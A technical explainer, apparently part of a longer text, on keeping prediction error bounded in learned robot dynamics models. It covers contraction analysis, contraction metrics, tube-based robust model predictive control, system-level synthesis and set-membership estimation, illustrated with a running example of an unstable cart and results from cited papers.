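Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, provide evidence from real flights. They trained a small network on 20,000 simulated ten-second flights by 500 variants of a quadrotor, with different masses, drag and motors. To isolate compounding, they divided the error of a rollout by the error of the same model when it receives the true past states. After 60 steps, or three seconds, the ratio was about 2.4 for an ordinary recursive model and 1.4 for theirs, which predicts a compact internal representation of the state. They also compared the average errors of several designs:

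| Model | Position error | Attitude error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recursive model | 8.80 m | 53.4° |
| The same, with a training penalty for breaking physical laws | 7.12 m | 49.1° |
| SkyJEPA without built-in physics | 5.56 m | 40.2° |
| SkyJEPA with built-in physics | 1.43 m | 4.7° |

Most of the improvement came from the built-in physics. In the last version, the network supplies only corrections to the accelerations, and standard equations of motion turn these into speed, position and attitude. Adding the same equations to a different internal representation gave almost the same result, 1.53 metres. In outdoor flights without further training, the full system followed a figure of eight with an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary model. The controller looked only 15 steps ahead, or 0.75 seconds, and replanned after each action.

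None of these averages can serve as ε, but the built-in physics would also make a bound easier to obtain. The equations that turn acceleration into position are exact apart from small time-step errors, so the engineer has to bound only the error in acceleration. If that error never exceeded 0.1 metres per second squared, the position error would be at most 0.45 metres after three seconds, and this bound would grow with the square of time. The bound holds only if the acceleration error stays within its limit as the other errors build up. In a quadrotor, a wrong attitude points the thrust in the wrong direction, so the proof has to bound the attitude error first.

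## Making errors die out: contraction and limits on stretching

Building physics into a learned model lowers its one-step error, but while L is above 1, a smaller error only lengthens the horizon over which the error bound is useful. For the bound to stay useful over any horizon, L must be below 1. A system with L below 1 is *contracting*, which means any two of its trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate.

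### Contraction in steps and in continuous time

When L is below 1, the bound from the error recursion levels off at ε/(1 − L), where each step removes as much old error as it adds new error. A bound that starts above this limit falls towards it, and halving ε halves the final uncertainty.

To find L, the engineer computes the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one. It describes how a step stretches and turns a tiny displacement. If it stretches tiny displacements by at most a factor of L everywhere in a convex region, then the distance between any two states there grows by at most the same factor, because the straight line between them consists of tiny displacements.

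In the scalar example, the controller u = −0.4x turns the factor 1.2 into 0.8 and keeps the half-width below 0.5. But the push reaches its limit of 0.3 at |x| = 0.75, and beyond that point the factor is 1.2 again. The proof must therefore also show that the cart stays within |x| ≤ 0.75.

In continuous time, the corresponding quantity is the *matrix measure* μ, another name for the logarithmic norm that helped to detect slack. Maidens and Arcak (2015), in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Matrix Measures*, define it as the limit of

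(‖I + tA‖ − 1)/t

as the time t shrinks to zero. A is the Jacobian of the rate of change, I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. If μ is at most −c throughout a region, distances shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct). A disturbance that moves the state at a speed of at most w then causes an error of at most w/c.

An ordinary Lipschitz constant can't be negative, so a continuous-time bound based on it grows exponentially even when the system contracts. The matrix measure μ is a *one-sided* Lipschitz constant. It measures only the part of the velocity difference that points along the line between two states, so rotation doesn't affect it. Liu and colleagues tested a system that spirals inwards, with an ordinary constant of 4.12 and μ = −1. Over two units of time, the bound from the ordinary constant allows distances to grow about 3,800-fold,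 but they actually shrink to 0.135 of their starting size.

### The choice of distance

Whether a system contracts can depend on how the engineer measures distance. Take

next x = 0.5x + 2y
next y = 0.5y.

In straight-line distance, one step can stretch an error by a factor of 2.12, so the bound after ten steps is about 1,800 times the initial error. Yet every error dies out, because y halves at each step and soon adds almost nothing to x.

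Suppose the engineer measures the length of (x, 10y) instead. The step then adds only 0.2 times the second coordinate to the first, and the factor falls to 0.61. Over ten steps this gives 0.007. Converting back to ordinary distance costs up to a factor of 10, since an initial error of 1 in y counts as 10, so the final bound is 0.07. Other weights give these results:

| Weight on y | Factor per step | Bound after ten steps | Limit with a new error of ε per step |
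|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 1,800 | none |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 19ε |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 26ε |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 204ε |
| True value | | 0.04 | about 9ε |

A larger weight gives faster contraction but loosens the bound more in the conversion, so the lowest contraction factor doesn't give the best bound. Maidens and Arcak handle this trade-off by choosing new weights at every step to minimise the volume of the computed set. On a circuit model with two variables, this raised the computing time from 158 to 7,979 seconds.

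No choice of weights can bring the factor below the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue, which is 0.5 here. Reweighting removes temporary growth but can't stabilise an unstable system such as the cart without control, whose factor is 1.2 in any units.

A nonlinear system may need a distance that varies from place to place. A *metric* assigns a matrix M(x) to each state and gives a tiny displacement δ there the squared length δᵀM(x)δ. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine showed in 1998 that the system contracts at rate λ if

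Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM

has no positive eigenvalue at any state, where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the motion. If the eigenvalues of M always lie between a and b, an initial error shrinks at least as fast as √(b/a)·e^(−λt) times its starting size. The factor √(b/a) is the cost of conversion.

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) uses the test system x′ = −x, y′ = x² − y. In ordinary distance, nearby solutions can separate wherever |x| is above 1. The coordinates x and y + x² both decay at rate 1, and expressing distance in those coordinates in terms of x and y gives a metric that varies with x. But a constant metric is enough for the region with |x| up to 2, where giving x a weight of 4 guarantees a rate of 0.5. Constant metrics are worth trying before more elaborate ones.

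### Finding a metric

If the metric M is constant and the rate is fixed, the condition at each state is a *linear matrix inequality*, in which the unknown entries of M appear only linearly. Standard optimisation software can solve for them. A region contains infinitely many states, but if every Jacobian in it is a weighted average of a few extreme matrices, the engineer only needs to impose the condition on those extreme matrices.

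If the dynamics are polynomial, the entries of M can be polynomials too. *Sum-of-squares programming* looks for coefficients that let us rewrite the required inequality so that it has the form "a sum of squares is non-negative", which is true at every state.

A neural network can represent more complicated metrics. It outputs a matrix Θ(x), and the program sets M = ΘᵀΘ + aI with a > 0, so M is a valid metric whatever the network outputs. Training then penalises violations of the contraction condition at sampled states. The resulting metric is only a candidate until a proof shows that the condition also holds at the states in between.

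### Feedback that creates contraction

Most machines don't contract by themselves, so the controller has to make them contract. In *Control Contraction Metrics*, Manchester and Slotine (2015) worked out when this is possible. Displacements that the control can't directly reduce, as measured by the metric, must shrink unaided, and the control can shrink the rest. This condition is convex when written in terms of the inverse of M, so the same optimisation methods can search for a metric before anyone has designed a controller.

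The controller then follows any feasible planned trajectory by repeating three steps:

1. Measure the state and find the shortest path, as measured by the metric, from the planned state to the measured one.
2. Start with the planned control and move along that path, adding the small correction at each point that makes the path there shrink.
3. Apply the control obtained at the far end.

With a constant metric the shortest path is a straight line. Otherwise the controller has to search for it while the machine runs.

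Manchester and Slotine tried this on an unstable system with three variables and found the metric in 0.4 seconds. From a distant starting point, a standard linear controller diverged after about two seconds, while the new one brought the system to rest. *An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"* (2017) later added to the main theorem a missing limit on how much each control input can itself stretch displacements. The three-variable example satisfies this limit because Manchester and Slotine had already restricted the metric so that the inputs cause no stretching.

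The theory also assumes unlimited control. The push acts directly on the cart's only variable, so with no limit on the push, feedback can make errors shrink at any rate. But if the push is limited to 0.3, a cart beyond 1.5 rolls away even in still air.

### Checking a learned metric over a whole region

Preciado's basic check evaluates the largest eigenvalue of the contraction matrix at grid points. If this eigenvalue changes by at most K per unit of distance and every state lies within τ of a grid point, the check succeeds when the eigenvalue is at most −Kτ at every grid point. A valid metric can fail the check if the grid is too coarse, and refining the grid quickly becomes impossible as variables are added. For a region extending 1 in each direction, with K = 10 and a true margin of 0.1, Preciado's formula gives a sufficient grid of about 20,000 points for two variables and 10²⁵ for ten.

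*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) avoids the grid by bounding every entry of the matrix over a whole box of states. The method then requires the largest eigenvalue of any matrix within those bounds. Testing every combination of extreme entries would take 2^(n²) checks for n variables, but a theorem by Jiří Rohn reduces this to 2ⁿ. For ten variables, that is 1,024 checks instead of more than 10³⁰. The paper also rearranges the formula to reduce the dependency problem. In a one-variable example, this narrows the range from between −5.75 and 1.5, which is inconclusive, to between −5 and 0, which proves contraction.

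They used this check when training a controller and metric for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Training took under 11 minutes and certified a region that extends 10 metres in each direction and allows tilts of up to 22.5°. But the guarantee is weak in practice. The certified rate is 0.1 per second and √(b/a) can be as large as 7, so the error bound can start at seven times the initial error and take about 20 seconds to fall back to it. Based on these constants alone, the bound allows a position error of about 7 metres under an unmodelled acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared. A set of possible states that wide would include tilts far beyond the certified range, where the guarantee no longer applies.

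Two other methods use similar tools. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) splits the region into smaller boxes, but Harapanahalli and colleagues point out that its eigenvalue test can reject valid matrices even when no entry is uncertain. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) first proves that the system can't leave the region, then avoids Jacobians by comparing pairs of nearby states before and after a step.

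Contraction inside a region bounds the distance between two trajectories only while a path connecting them also stays inside. Preciado notes that it isn't enough for the two trajectories themselves to stay in a box. It is enough for the region to be convex and for the system never to leave it. Harapanahalli and colleagues don't prove that their region has this property, and some of their simulated flights left the region before returning.

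### When the model contracts but the machine may not

A certificate for a model carries over to the real machine only if the model is accurate enough. Preciado's theorem requires a bound on the model's error and another on the error's Jacobian, because a tiny error can have a steep slope. Suppose the model is x′ = −x and the real system is x′ = −x + 0.001 sin(10,000x). The model's error never exceeds 0.001, but nearby real solutions can separate at an exponential rate of up to 9.

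The Jacobian bound is needed to prove that the real system contracts. To prove that the prediction stays close to reality, the engineer needs only a bound on the size of the model error, which can be treated as a disturbance. In this example, the real state always stays within 0.001 of the prediction if both start at the same point.

### Learned models that cannot stretch

Engineers can also build a limit on stretching into the model. If a network's activation functions don't stretch distances, its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' largest stretching factors, so engineers can enforce any chosen cap by scaling down the weights. Preciado also cites work by Jaffe and colleagues, who build contraction into a network through learned changes of coordinates.

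Capping the model's factor doesn't help if the real system is unstable. Suppose a learned model of the cart, with the control off, is capped at a factor of 0.9. Across the safe range from −2 to 2, the true next position varies by 4.8 and the model's by at most 3.6, so the model must be wrong by at least 0.6 somewhere. Adding the gusts gives ε = 0.7, and the bound passes 2 at step 4. An accurate model with L = 1.2 allows a proof that covers 8 steps. The capped model's bound levels off at 7, and no lower cap brings that limit within the safe range.

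Chaotic systems pose the same problem, and *Beyond Myopic World Models* calls L > 1 "the norm rather than the exception" for them and for robots that make contact with objects. Contact can be worse than instability. A ball that just clips a ledge may have a next velocity that differs by 6 metres per second from that of a ball that just clears it. Any continuous model must then be wrong by at least 3 metres per second for some throws near the edge, whatever its Lipschitz constant. Capping the Lipschitz constant is useful when the real system contracts, for instance because feedback is already acting on it.

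Some developers of large models encourage contraction without enforcing it. *OmniNWM* (2025), a paper on a video world model for driving, calls a strict global cap computationally intractable. Adding noise during training lowered the model's average stretching factor from 1.08 to 0.94, measured with random perturbations on 150 sequences. An average like this can be below 1 even when errors grow in some direction. If a model multiplies errors by 0.9 in 999 directions and by 2 in one, random perturbations still shrink to about 0.9 times their original size on average. *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Model* (2026) derives the limit ε/(1 − λ) for the expected distance between two trajectories, and states that its λ is an average, not a worst-case Lipschitz constant.

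### How contraction affects the number of simulations

Contraction also reduces the number of simulation runs needed to estimate a reachable set. The number that Liu and colleagues derived scales with e^(nμT), where n is the number of state variables and T is the horizon. With six variables and a horizon of 2, a system with μ = 0.5 needs about 400 times as many runs as one with μ = 0, and a system with μ = −0.5 needs about 1/400 as many. In their test with the inward spiral, the number fell from about 30,000 at the start to about 100 at T = 2.75.

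The upper and lower limits on the number of runs needed depend on μ and T in the same way, but differ by a factor of 2·4ⁿ, or about 8,000 for six variables, and by logarithmic terms. Thin corners of the starting set also increase the number of runs needed, because few random points land in them. The lower limit doesn't apply to methods that use the equations and the starting set, or that choose new runs based on earlier ones, so these methods may need fewer runs.

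Maidens and Arcak's method uses the system's equations. It simulates one trajectory from the centre of a ball of starting states, bounds μ near that trajectory, and multiplies the ball's radius by e^(μΔt) at each time step Δt, adding an allowance for numerical error. This gives a guaranteed over-approximation of the reachable states. An expanding system may need many small starting balls to keep the over-approximation tight, but a contracting system needs only one, and its overestimate shrinks to zero as the horizon grows, apart from the numerical allowance.

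## Planning with feedback so that the uncertainty stays bounded

Feedback can make errors die out even in an unstable machine, but most machines also have to reach a destination. A planner has to choose a route, leave room on either side of it for deviations, and reserve enough control to correct them.

### Fixed actions and feedback rules

An *open-loop* plan is a list of controls that the machine carries out regardless of what happens. A *closed-loop* plan is a list of rules, one for each step, that give the control as a function of the state the machine measures at that step.

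In the scalar example, where the next x is 1.2x + u + w, an open-loop plan adds the same push u to every possible position. This can move the interval of possible positions but can't narrow it, so no open-loop plan has a proof that covers more than the 8 steps proved for the cart with its control off. With the feedback rule u = −0.7x, the factor 1.2 becomes 0.5. The interval's half-width then grows from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 and never exceeds 0.2.

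A controller that measures the state and replans at every step uses feedback, but its predictions may still be open-loop. In that case, it plans as though it would never take another measurement, so the sets of states it predicts are much wider than the sets the machine's state will actually stay within.

### From min-max control to tubes

Engineers usually call receding-horizon planning *model predictive control*, or MPC. The simplest kind plans as if there were no disturbances. *Robust MPC via Min-Max Differential Inequalities* (Villanueva, Quirynen and colleagues, 2016) notes that this works well in many applications because replanning corrects small deviations, but a large disturbance can still push the machine past a limit.

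*Open-loop min-max control*, one of the earliest remedies, picks the sequence of controls with the lowest worst-case cost among those that respect the limits under every disturbance. Subramanian, Lucia and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tube-enhanced Multi-stage MPC for Flexible Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems* that it performs poorly because the plan has only one control for each step, so it can't adapt to what has happened by then.

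*Feedback min-max control*, which Scokaert and Mayne described in 1998, plans rules for choosing controls instead of a fixed sequence of controls. A rule can be any function of the state, which gives the optimiser infinitely many unknowns. A *scenario tree* reduces them to a finite number. The tree starts at the present state and branches once for each extreme disturbance, then does the same from each resulting state. Each state in the tree gets its own control, which can depend on all the earlier disturbances but not on the next one, since that is still unknown. For a linear system, the extreme disturbances are enough because the states they produce include all the corners of the reachable set.

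The cart has two extreme gusts per step, so a tree for 20 steps ends in about a million states. Subramanian and colleagues draw a tree for a system with two extreme models and two extreme disturbances, which has four branches at every state and reaches a million states after ten steps. Dynamic programming, which works backward from the end of the plan, avoids the tree. Villanueva and colleagues point out that the computation it requires grows in proportion to the horizon but exponentially with the number of state variables.

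Most later work builds on tube-based planning, a compromise that two groups introduced at almost the same time around 2001. The engineer fixes one correction rule in advance, and the planner computes only the nominal trajectory, so the optimisation problem can be as small as one that ignores disturbances. The drawback is that one simple rule has to handle every deviation.

Subramanian and colleagues combine the two methods in a planner that branches for the first few steps and then follows each branch with a tube. With four branches per state and two steps of branching, it follows 16 tubes to the horizon instead of a million separate states. Another tube of fixed size, computed beforehand, absorbs the small disturbances, so they add no branches.

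### The tube method step by step

For a linear system, the method has five steps. The numbers are for the cart.

1. Split the state into a nominal part z and an error e, so that x = z + e. The nominal part follows next z = 1.2z + v, where v is the planned push.
2. Choose a gain for the correction. With a gain of 0.7, the actual push is u = v − 0.7e. Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one gives next e = 0.5e + w. The planned push has cancelled out, so the error behaves the same way along every route.
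3. Compute the *minimal robust invariant set*, the smallest set that the error can never leave under any allowed disturbance. Its half-width r satisfies r = 0.5r + 0.1, so r = 0.2.
4. Tighten the limits. The position limit of 2 becomes 1.8 for the nominal path. The correction may need a push of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which leaves 0.16 of the 0.3 for the plan.
5. Plan a nominal path within the tightened limits, and apply u = v − 0.7(x − z) at every step.

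The real cart then stays within the original limits as long as the nominal path stays within the tightened ones. The margin remains 0.2 no matter how many steps the plan covers.

With several variables, the minimal set is the infinite Minkowski sum of W, MW, M²W and so on, where W is the set of disturbances and M is the matrix that moves the error by one step. *Tube-based Robust Model Predictive Control for a Distributed Parameter System* (Ismail and Liu, 2020) uses a standard way to stop after finitely many terms. The program adds terms until the next one fits inside a copy of W shrunk by some factor α below 1, then multiplies the sum by 1/(1 − α). For the cart, the first three terms add up to 0.175 and the fourth is 0.125 times the first, so the result is 0.175/(1 − 0.125) = 0.2. This is exact for the cart, but in general the result is slightly too large, which keeps the method sound.

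The choice of gain determines how much room and control the plan has left:

| Gain | Factor on the error | Tube half-width | Nominal position limit | Push reserved | Push left for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 1.7 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.34 | none |

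A weak gain lets errors build up until correcting them takes a large push anyway. A gain of 1.2 is the best choice for this cart. It cancels each gust one step later, and any stronger gain overshoots.

### Why replanning is not safe by itself

It is tempting to skip all this and rely on frequent replanning. Suppose a planner looks one step ahead and accepts any push that keeps the next position within 2 under the worst gust. The cart is at x = 1.5, and the planner uses its full push of 0.3 towards the centre at every step, while the gusts blow outward at their maximum:

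| Position | Worst next position | One-step check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 | passes |
| 1.6 | 1.72 | passes |
| 1.72 | 1.86 | passes |
| 1.86 | 2.04 | fails, and no allowed push is better |

Three checks pass, and then there is no safe action. The cart could already no longer be kept safe under the worst gusts at x = 1.5, because beyond x = 1 the slope and the worst gust together are stronger than the strongest push, and the cart's distance past 1 grows by a factor of 1.2 per step.

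A longer horizon reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A planner that looks N steps ahead, with feedback in its predictions, accepts every position up to 1 + 1/1.2^N. With ten steps it would reject 1.5 but still accept 1.16, and with twenty it would still accept 1.02, though both accepted positions lead to a dead end later.

### Terminal sets and recursive feasibility

The standard fix is to require the plan to end in a *terminal set*, which is an invariant set for the nominal path. Once the path is inside, a simple known rule keeps it there forever without breaking the tightened limits. For the cart, the set |z| ≤ 0.8 works with the rule v = −0.2z. This push has magnitude at most 0.16 and exactly balances the slope, so the nominal position does not change.

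This condition gives the planner *recursive feasibility*, which means that if it can find a plan at the first step, it can find one at every later step. The proof constructs the next plan from the current one. Suppose the current plan has nominal positions z₀ to z_N and pushes v₀ to v_(N−1), the real position is within 0.2 of z₀, and z_N is in the terminal set.

1. The cart applies v₀ − 0.7(x − z₀). Because the error can't leave its invariant set, the new position is within 0.2 of z₁, whatever the gust.
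2. Drop v₀ from the plan and add −0.2z_N at the end.
3. The positions z₁ to z_N and the pushes v₁ to v_(N−1) met the tightened limits before, and they still do. The added push is at most 0.16, and the path ends at z_N again, inside the terminal set.

The shifted plan is therefore valid, so the optimiser has at least one valid plan to use, though it may find a better one. The same argument applies at every later step, so planning only N steps ahead each time guarantees that there will always be a valid plan.

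With this terminal set, the planner finds no valid plan from 1.5, and it never steers the cart there from a position where a valid plan exists. The nominal path stays within 0.8 and the real cart within 1.0. No controller could guarantee safety from beyond 1.0, so in this example the tube doesn't rule out any position from which safety could be guaranteed. With more variables it usually does, and finding a good terminal set takes substantial computation.

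The proof depends on how the planner uses a new measurement. *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues, 2021) describes three options. The planner can continue the old nominal path and use the measurement only in the correction rule, which makes the analysis easiest. It can restart the nominal path at the measured state, which isn't always an improvement. Or it can let the optimiser choose any nominal start whose tube contains the measured state, which works from more starting states and converges faster.

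In the cart example, restarting the plan from the measured position can fail. Suppose the nominal position is 0.8 and the measured one is 1.0. If the planner moves the nominal position to 1.0 and keeps a tube of constant width, even the strongest planned push of 0.16 lets the nominal position drift to 1.04 and beyond. No valid plan then exists, although the old path, continued from 0.8, would have remained valid.

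The shifted plan is also useful when the optimiser fails or runs out of time. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses the previous plan as a fallback while a robot learns by trial and error. The learning program proposes an action, and the planner looks for the closest action that has a tube-based plan ending in a safe set. The plan has to work for every one of several learned models. The method broke the safety limits much less often than other learning methods, and adding a rough physical model could bring the violations down to zero. It doesn't give a worst-case guarantee, because the tubes are built from the models' own estimates of their uncertainty and the error propagation drops the linearisation error instead of bounding it.

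### Tubes that change size

The tube described so far is *rigid*, with the same shape and size at every step. This makes it larger than necessary just after an exact measurement, when the error is zero and can grow only to 0.1 after one step and 0.15 after two.

In a *homothetic* tube, the shape is fixed but the planner chooses its size and centre at each step. An *elastic* tube can also stretch by different amounts in different directions. In a *configuration-constrained* tube, the planner moves the corners of the shape and chooses a separate control for each corner. According to Ghiasi, Kiumarsi and Modares (2025, *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes*), the computation needed for this last kind grows with the horizon and with the complexity of the shape.

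A tube of variable size helps most when the uncertainty depends on what the machine does. Schwenkel and colleagues consider delays and unmodelled vibrations, which matter more when the machine moves abruptly. Their planner predicts the tube's size with a stable recursion for a single number, much like r = 0.5r + 0.1 for the cart, except that the added term depends on the planned motion. More abrupt plans get wider tubes, so the planner can trade speed against safety margin.

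Ghiasi and colleagues let the gain change too. Their program alternates between planning the nominal path and updating the tube and the gain, using a model that it refines with measured data. They require the tube to be *contractive*, meaning that each step moves every error in the set into a smaller copy of that set. The minimal tube can't meet this requirement. For the cart, an error of 0.2 can stay at 0.2, whereas errors up to 0.4 shrink to at most 0.3. A contractive tube is therefore wider than necessary, but the one of half-width 0.4 would remain invariant even if the gusts were twice as strong as assumed.

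### Planning the feedback as well

A planner can do better still if it chooses the corrections along with the path. Optimising the gain K directly is awkward because the error contains powers of (1.2 − K), which make the problem non-convex. After three steps, the error contains (1.2 − K)² times the first gust, and the powers get higher over longer horizons.

*Disturbance feedback* avoids the powers. Each planned control is a fixed value plus a separate multiple of each past disturbance. The machine can calculate these disturbances by comparing each measured state with the one it predicted. The future states then depend linearly on the multipliers, so standard solvers can find the best multipliers. But a plan of N steps needs N(N − 1)/2 multipliers (matrices when there are several variables), which is 45 for ten steps and 190 for twenty.

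In *system-level synthesis*, the unknowns are the responses of the states and controls to each disturbance, which the planner chooses subject to the equations of motion. Sieber, Bennani and Zeilinger (2021), in *A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control*, proved that over a finite horizon this allows the same trajectories as disturbance feedback. They also proposed a version that takes less computation, the system-level tube, in which the response to a disturbance depends only on how long ago it occurred. The number of unknowns therefore grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square.

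They compared the three methods on a system with two variables and a horizon of ten steps, with 10,000 random disturbance sequences. The numbers of unknowns below follow from their formulas:

| | Rigid tube | System-level tube | Disturbance feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns to optimise | 33 | 198 | 363 |
| Mean computing time | 6.9 ms | 33.5 ms | 53.2 ms |
| Mean cost of the motion | 30.4 | 26.4 | 24.6 |
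| Disturbance bound at which no plan is left | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Disturbance feedback cut the cost by 19% compared with the rigid tube but took nearly eight times as long. The system-level tube achieved about 70% of that reduction. The last row matters more for a safety proof, because an engineer who finds no plan with a rigid tube at 0.14 may still find one with another method.

Model error complicates the comparison, because its effect depends on the planned path and the planned corrections. Sieber, Didier and Zeilinger (2024), in *Computationally Efficient System Level Tube-MPC for Uncertain Systems*, have the planner optimise a bound on the combined effect of model error and disturbance while it plans. They timed eight methods on another system with two variables:

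| Method | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Homothetic tubes, three versions | 5 ms, 54 ms, 644 ms | 6 ms, 108 ms, 1,959 ms |
| Elastic tube | 8 ms | 10 ms |
| Disturbance feedback with bounds computed beforehand, two versions | 11 ms, 28 ms | 48 ms, 105 ms |
| System-level, horizon shrinks as the task proceeds | 27 ms | 83 ms |
| System-level, full horizon at every step (the new method) | 34 ms | 100 ms |

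The two system-level methods found plans from more starting states than the others did, especially when the uncertainty was large. The times differ more within the homothetic group than between most of the groups, so the type of tube alone doesn't reliably indicate how long a method takes. The older system-level method found plans from somewhat more starting states than the new one, but its guarantee covers only tasks of fixed length. The new one has a terminal set and a proof of recursive feasibility, and its average cost of motion was 9% lower.

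The new method was also tested on a model of a small rocket-like vehicle with six variables, a 5% uncertainty in two parameters and sideways gusts of 2 metres per second. The older method could not be used because no invariant set with flat faces could be computed for the full uncertain model. The new method needs such a set only for a simpler model with disturbances alone. Computing one plan took 720 milliseconds, which is too slow for most flying machines, so the work was split between a fast program that replans the path in 17 milliseconds and a slow one that updates the tubes every tenth step. This made the motion 8% worse as measured by the objective the planner minimises. The guarantee still held because the fast program always keeps the shifted tubes from its last plan as a fallback.

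Faster algorithms have since made long horizons more practical. The algorithm in *Fast System Level Synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) alternates between planning the path with fixed margins and computing the best corrections for that path, which gives new margins. It computes the corrections for each disturbance separately, as a small problem with a well-known fast solution. The work in one round grows with the square of the horizon, compared with the cube for an earlier specialised solver. On a chain of masses joined by springs, the algorithm was up to 1,000 times faster than two commercial solvers. It can also stop early safely, because the path after any round respects the limits.

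*Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (2026) runs this calculation on a graphics processor. Many operations run in parallel, so the number of sequential stages grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, and computing a plan takes milliseconds. The method maintained safety in every test, both in simulation and on real humanoid and four-legged robots. These results suggest that it is fast and practical, but guaranteeing the robots' safety would still require a justified bound on their model error.

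### When the tube fails

Limited control is the most common difficulty. The cart's error shrinks only if the controller can apply the correction. Suppose an engineer tightens the position limit but forgets to tighten the control limit, and the plan uses the full push of 0.3. An error of 0.2 that needs more push in the same direction then gets no correction. It grows to 0.34, 0.51 and 0.71 over the next three steps, as it would in an open-loop plan, while the computed tube still has a half-width of 0.2.

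Tightening both limits prevents this, but it may leave the planner with no feasible plans. With a gain of 0.7, the correction needs 1.4 times the largest gust, so it uses all of the cart's push once gusts reach 0.214. With a gain of 1.2, this happens at 0.25. Above 0.25, no controller can guarantee the cart's safety forever. An empty set of plans at 0.23 is therefore due to the choice of gain, but at 0.27 no gain could provide that guarantee. It is worth trying another gain or a more flexible tube before concluding that a task is impossible.

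Treating model error as an ordinary disturbance can also use up the margin. Ismail and Liu note that the tube then grows with the region in which the machine may move. If the cart's coefficient is again uncertain by 0.05, model error and gusts together can reach 0.2 at the edge of the safe range, and the method can guarantee safety only for positions up to 0.5. If the engineer instead limits the plan to positions up to 0.8, the model error is at most 0.04, and the guarantee covers all of that smaller region.

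Ismail and Liu avoid the larger bound with a shortcut for their application, a warehouse crane with a flexible mast. They compute an invariant set for each of several extreme linear models and enclose all of these sets in one convex shape. This assumes that the model stays constant, but the crane's behaviour changes as its load moves up and down. A shape built from sets that are each invariant for one model need not be invariant when the model changes between steps. Their simulations went well, but a proof would require checking the combined shape against every model.

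Nonlinear dynamics undermine the second step of the method, because the planned control no longer cancels out of the error equation. The error then behaves differently in different places, and the tube also has to cover the linearisation error. For a cart with some curvature H in its dynamics, the half-width has to satisfy

r = 0.5r + ½H·r² + 0.1.

With H = 1, the tube widens from 0.2 to 0.28. When H exceeds 1.25, the equation has no solution, so this calculation does not give a bound on the tube, even though the feedback halves small errors at every step.

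Leeman and colleagues extend their planner to this case by adding a term for the worst curvature and optimising the path, the corrections and the linearisation error together. Their method requires smooth dynamics, which excludes impacts and sudden mode switches. The continuous-time tubes of Villanueva and colleagues require that everywhere on the tube's surface, some allowed control can keep the state from crossing it under the worst disturbance, which leaves the form of the correction open. The control has to enter the equations linearly, and the computation is practical only for simple shapes such as ellipsoids, which add slack of their own. A contraction metric also gives a tube for a nonlinear system, within the region where its certificate holds.

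## Using measurements to shrink the set of possible states

The tubes in the cart example assume the controller knows the cart's exact position at every step. Real sensors have errors, and many machines measure only some of their state variables. *Set-membership estimation* still gives a set of states guaranteed to contain the true one, as long as sensor errors stay within known bounds. Each reading rules out some states, which undoes part of the set's growth since the last reading.

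### Predict, measure, intersect

The method repeats three steps:

1. Move the current set forward one step with the model, and add every allowed disturbance.
2. Collect all the states that could have produced the new reading, given the bound on the sensor's error.
3. Keep only the states that belong to both sets.

If the model, the starting set and the error bounds are right, the true state is in both sets and so remains after the third step. Cong, Wang and Zhou (2022) note in *Stability of Linear Set-Membership Filters* that, for linear systems, no other method can guarantee a smaller set if the starting range is exactly right.

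Suppose a sensor measures the cart's position to within 0.15, and the controller knows which pushes it has applied. After a reading y, the cart must be between y − 0.15 and y + 0.15, so the half-width of the set of possible positions is at most 0.15. By the next step it has grown to at most 1.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.28, and the next reading brings it back to 0.15 or less.

A surprising reading is more informative than an expected one. Suppose the predicted interval runs from −0.28 to 0.28 and the measurement error is at most 0.15. A reading of 0 narrows the interval to between −0.15 and 0.15. A reading of 0.4 allows positions from 0.25 to 0.55, but the prediction rules out those above 0.28, so only positions from 0.25 to 0.28 remain.

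If the cart measures its position only every fifth step, the half-width can grow to 0.28, 0.44, 0.62, 0.85 and then 1.12 before the next reading. A half-width of 1.12 is too wide, because no controller can guarantee the safety of a cart more than 1 from the top of the ridge. With a reading every fourth step, the half-width grows only to 0.85, and the available push is just enough to keep every possible position within 1.

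### Comparison with the Kalman filter

Most engineers estimate states with a *Kalman filter*, which also alternates between predicting and correcting. It uses the variances of the disturbances and sensor errors, and returns a best estimate with a standard deviation. Holzinger and Althoff (2026), in *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*, consider this sufficient for applications that are not safety-critical.

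If the cart's gusts and sensor errors are independent and uniformly distributed, the filter's standard deviation settles at about 0.064. Its 95% interval is then ±0.13, only slightly narrower than the guaranteed ±0.15, and the cart is outside it about one time in twenty. But if the sensor always reads 0.15 too high, which the error bound allows, the filter's estimate in still air settles 0.18 from the true position. The cart is then permanently outside the 95% interval but still inside the set-membership interval.

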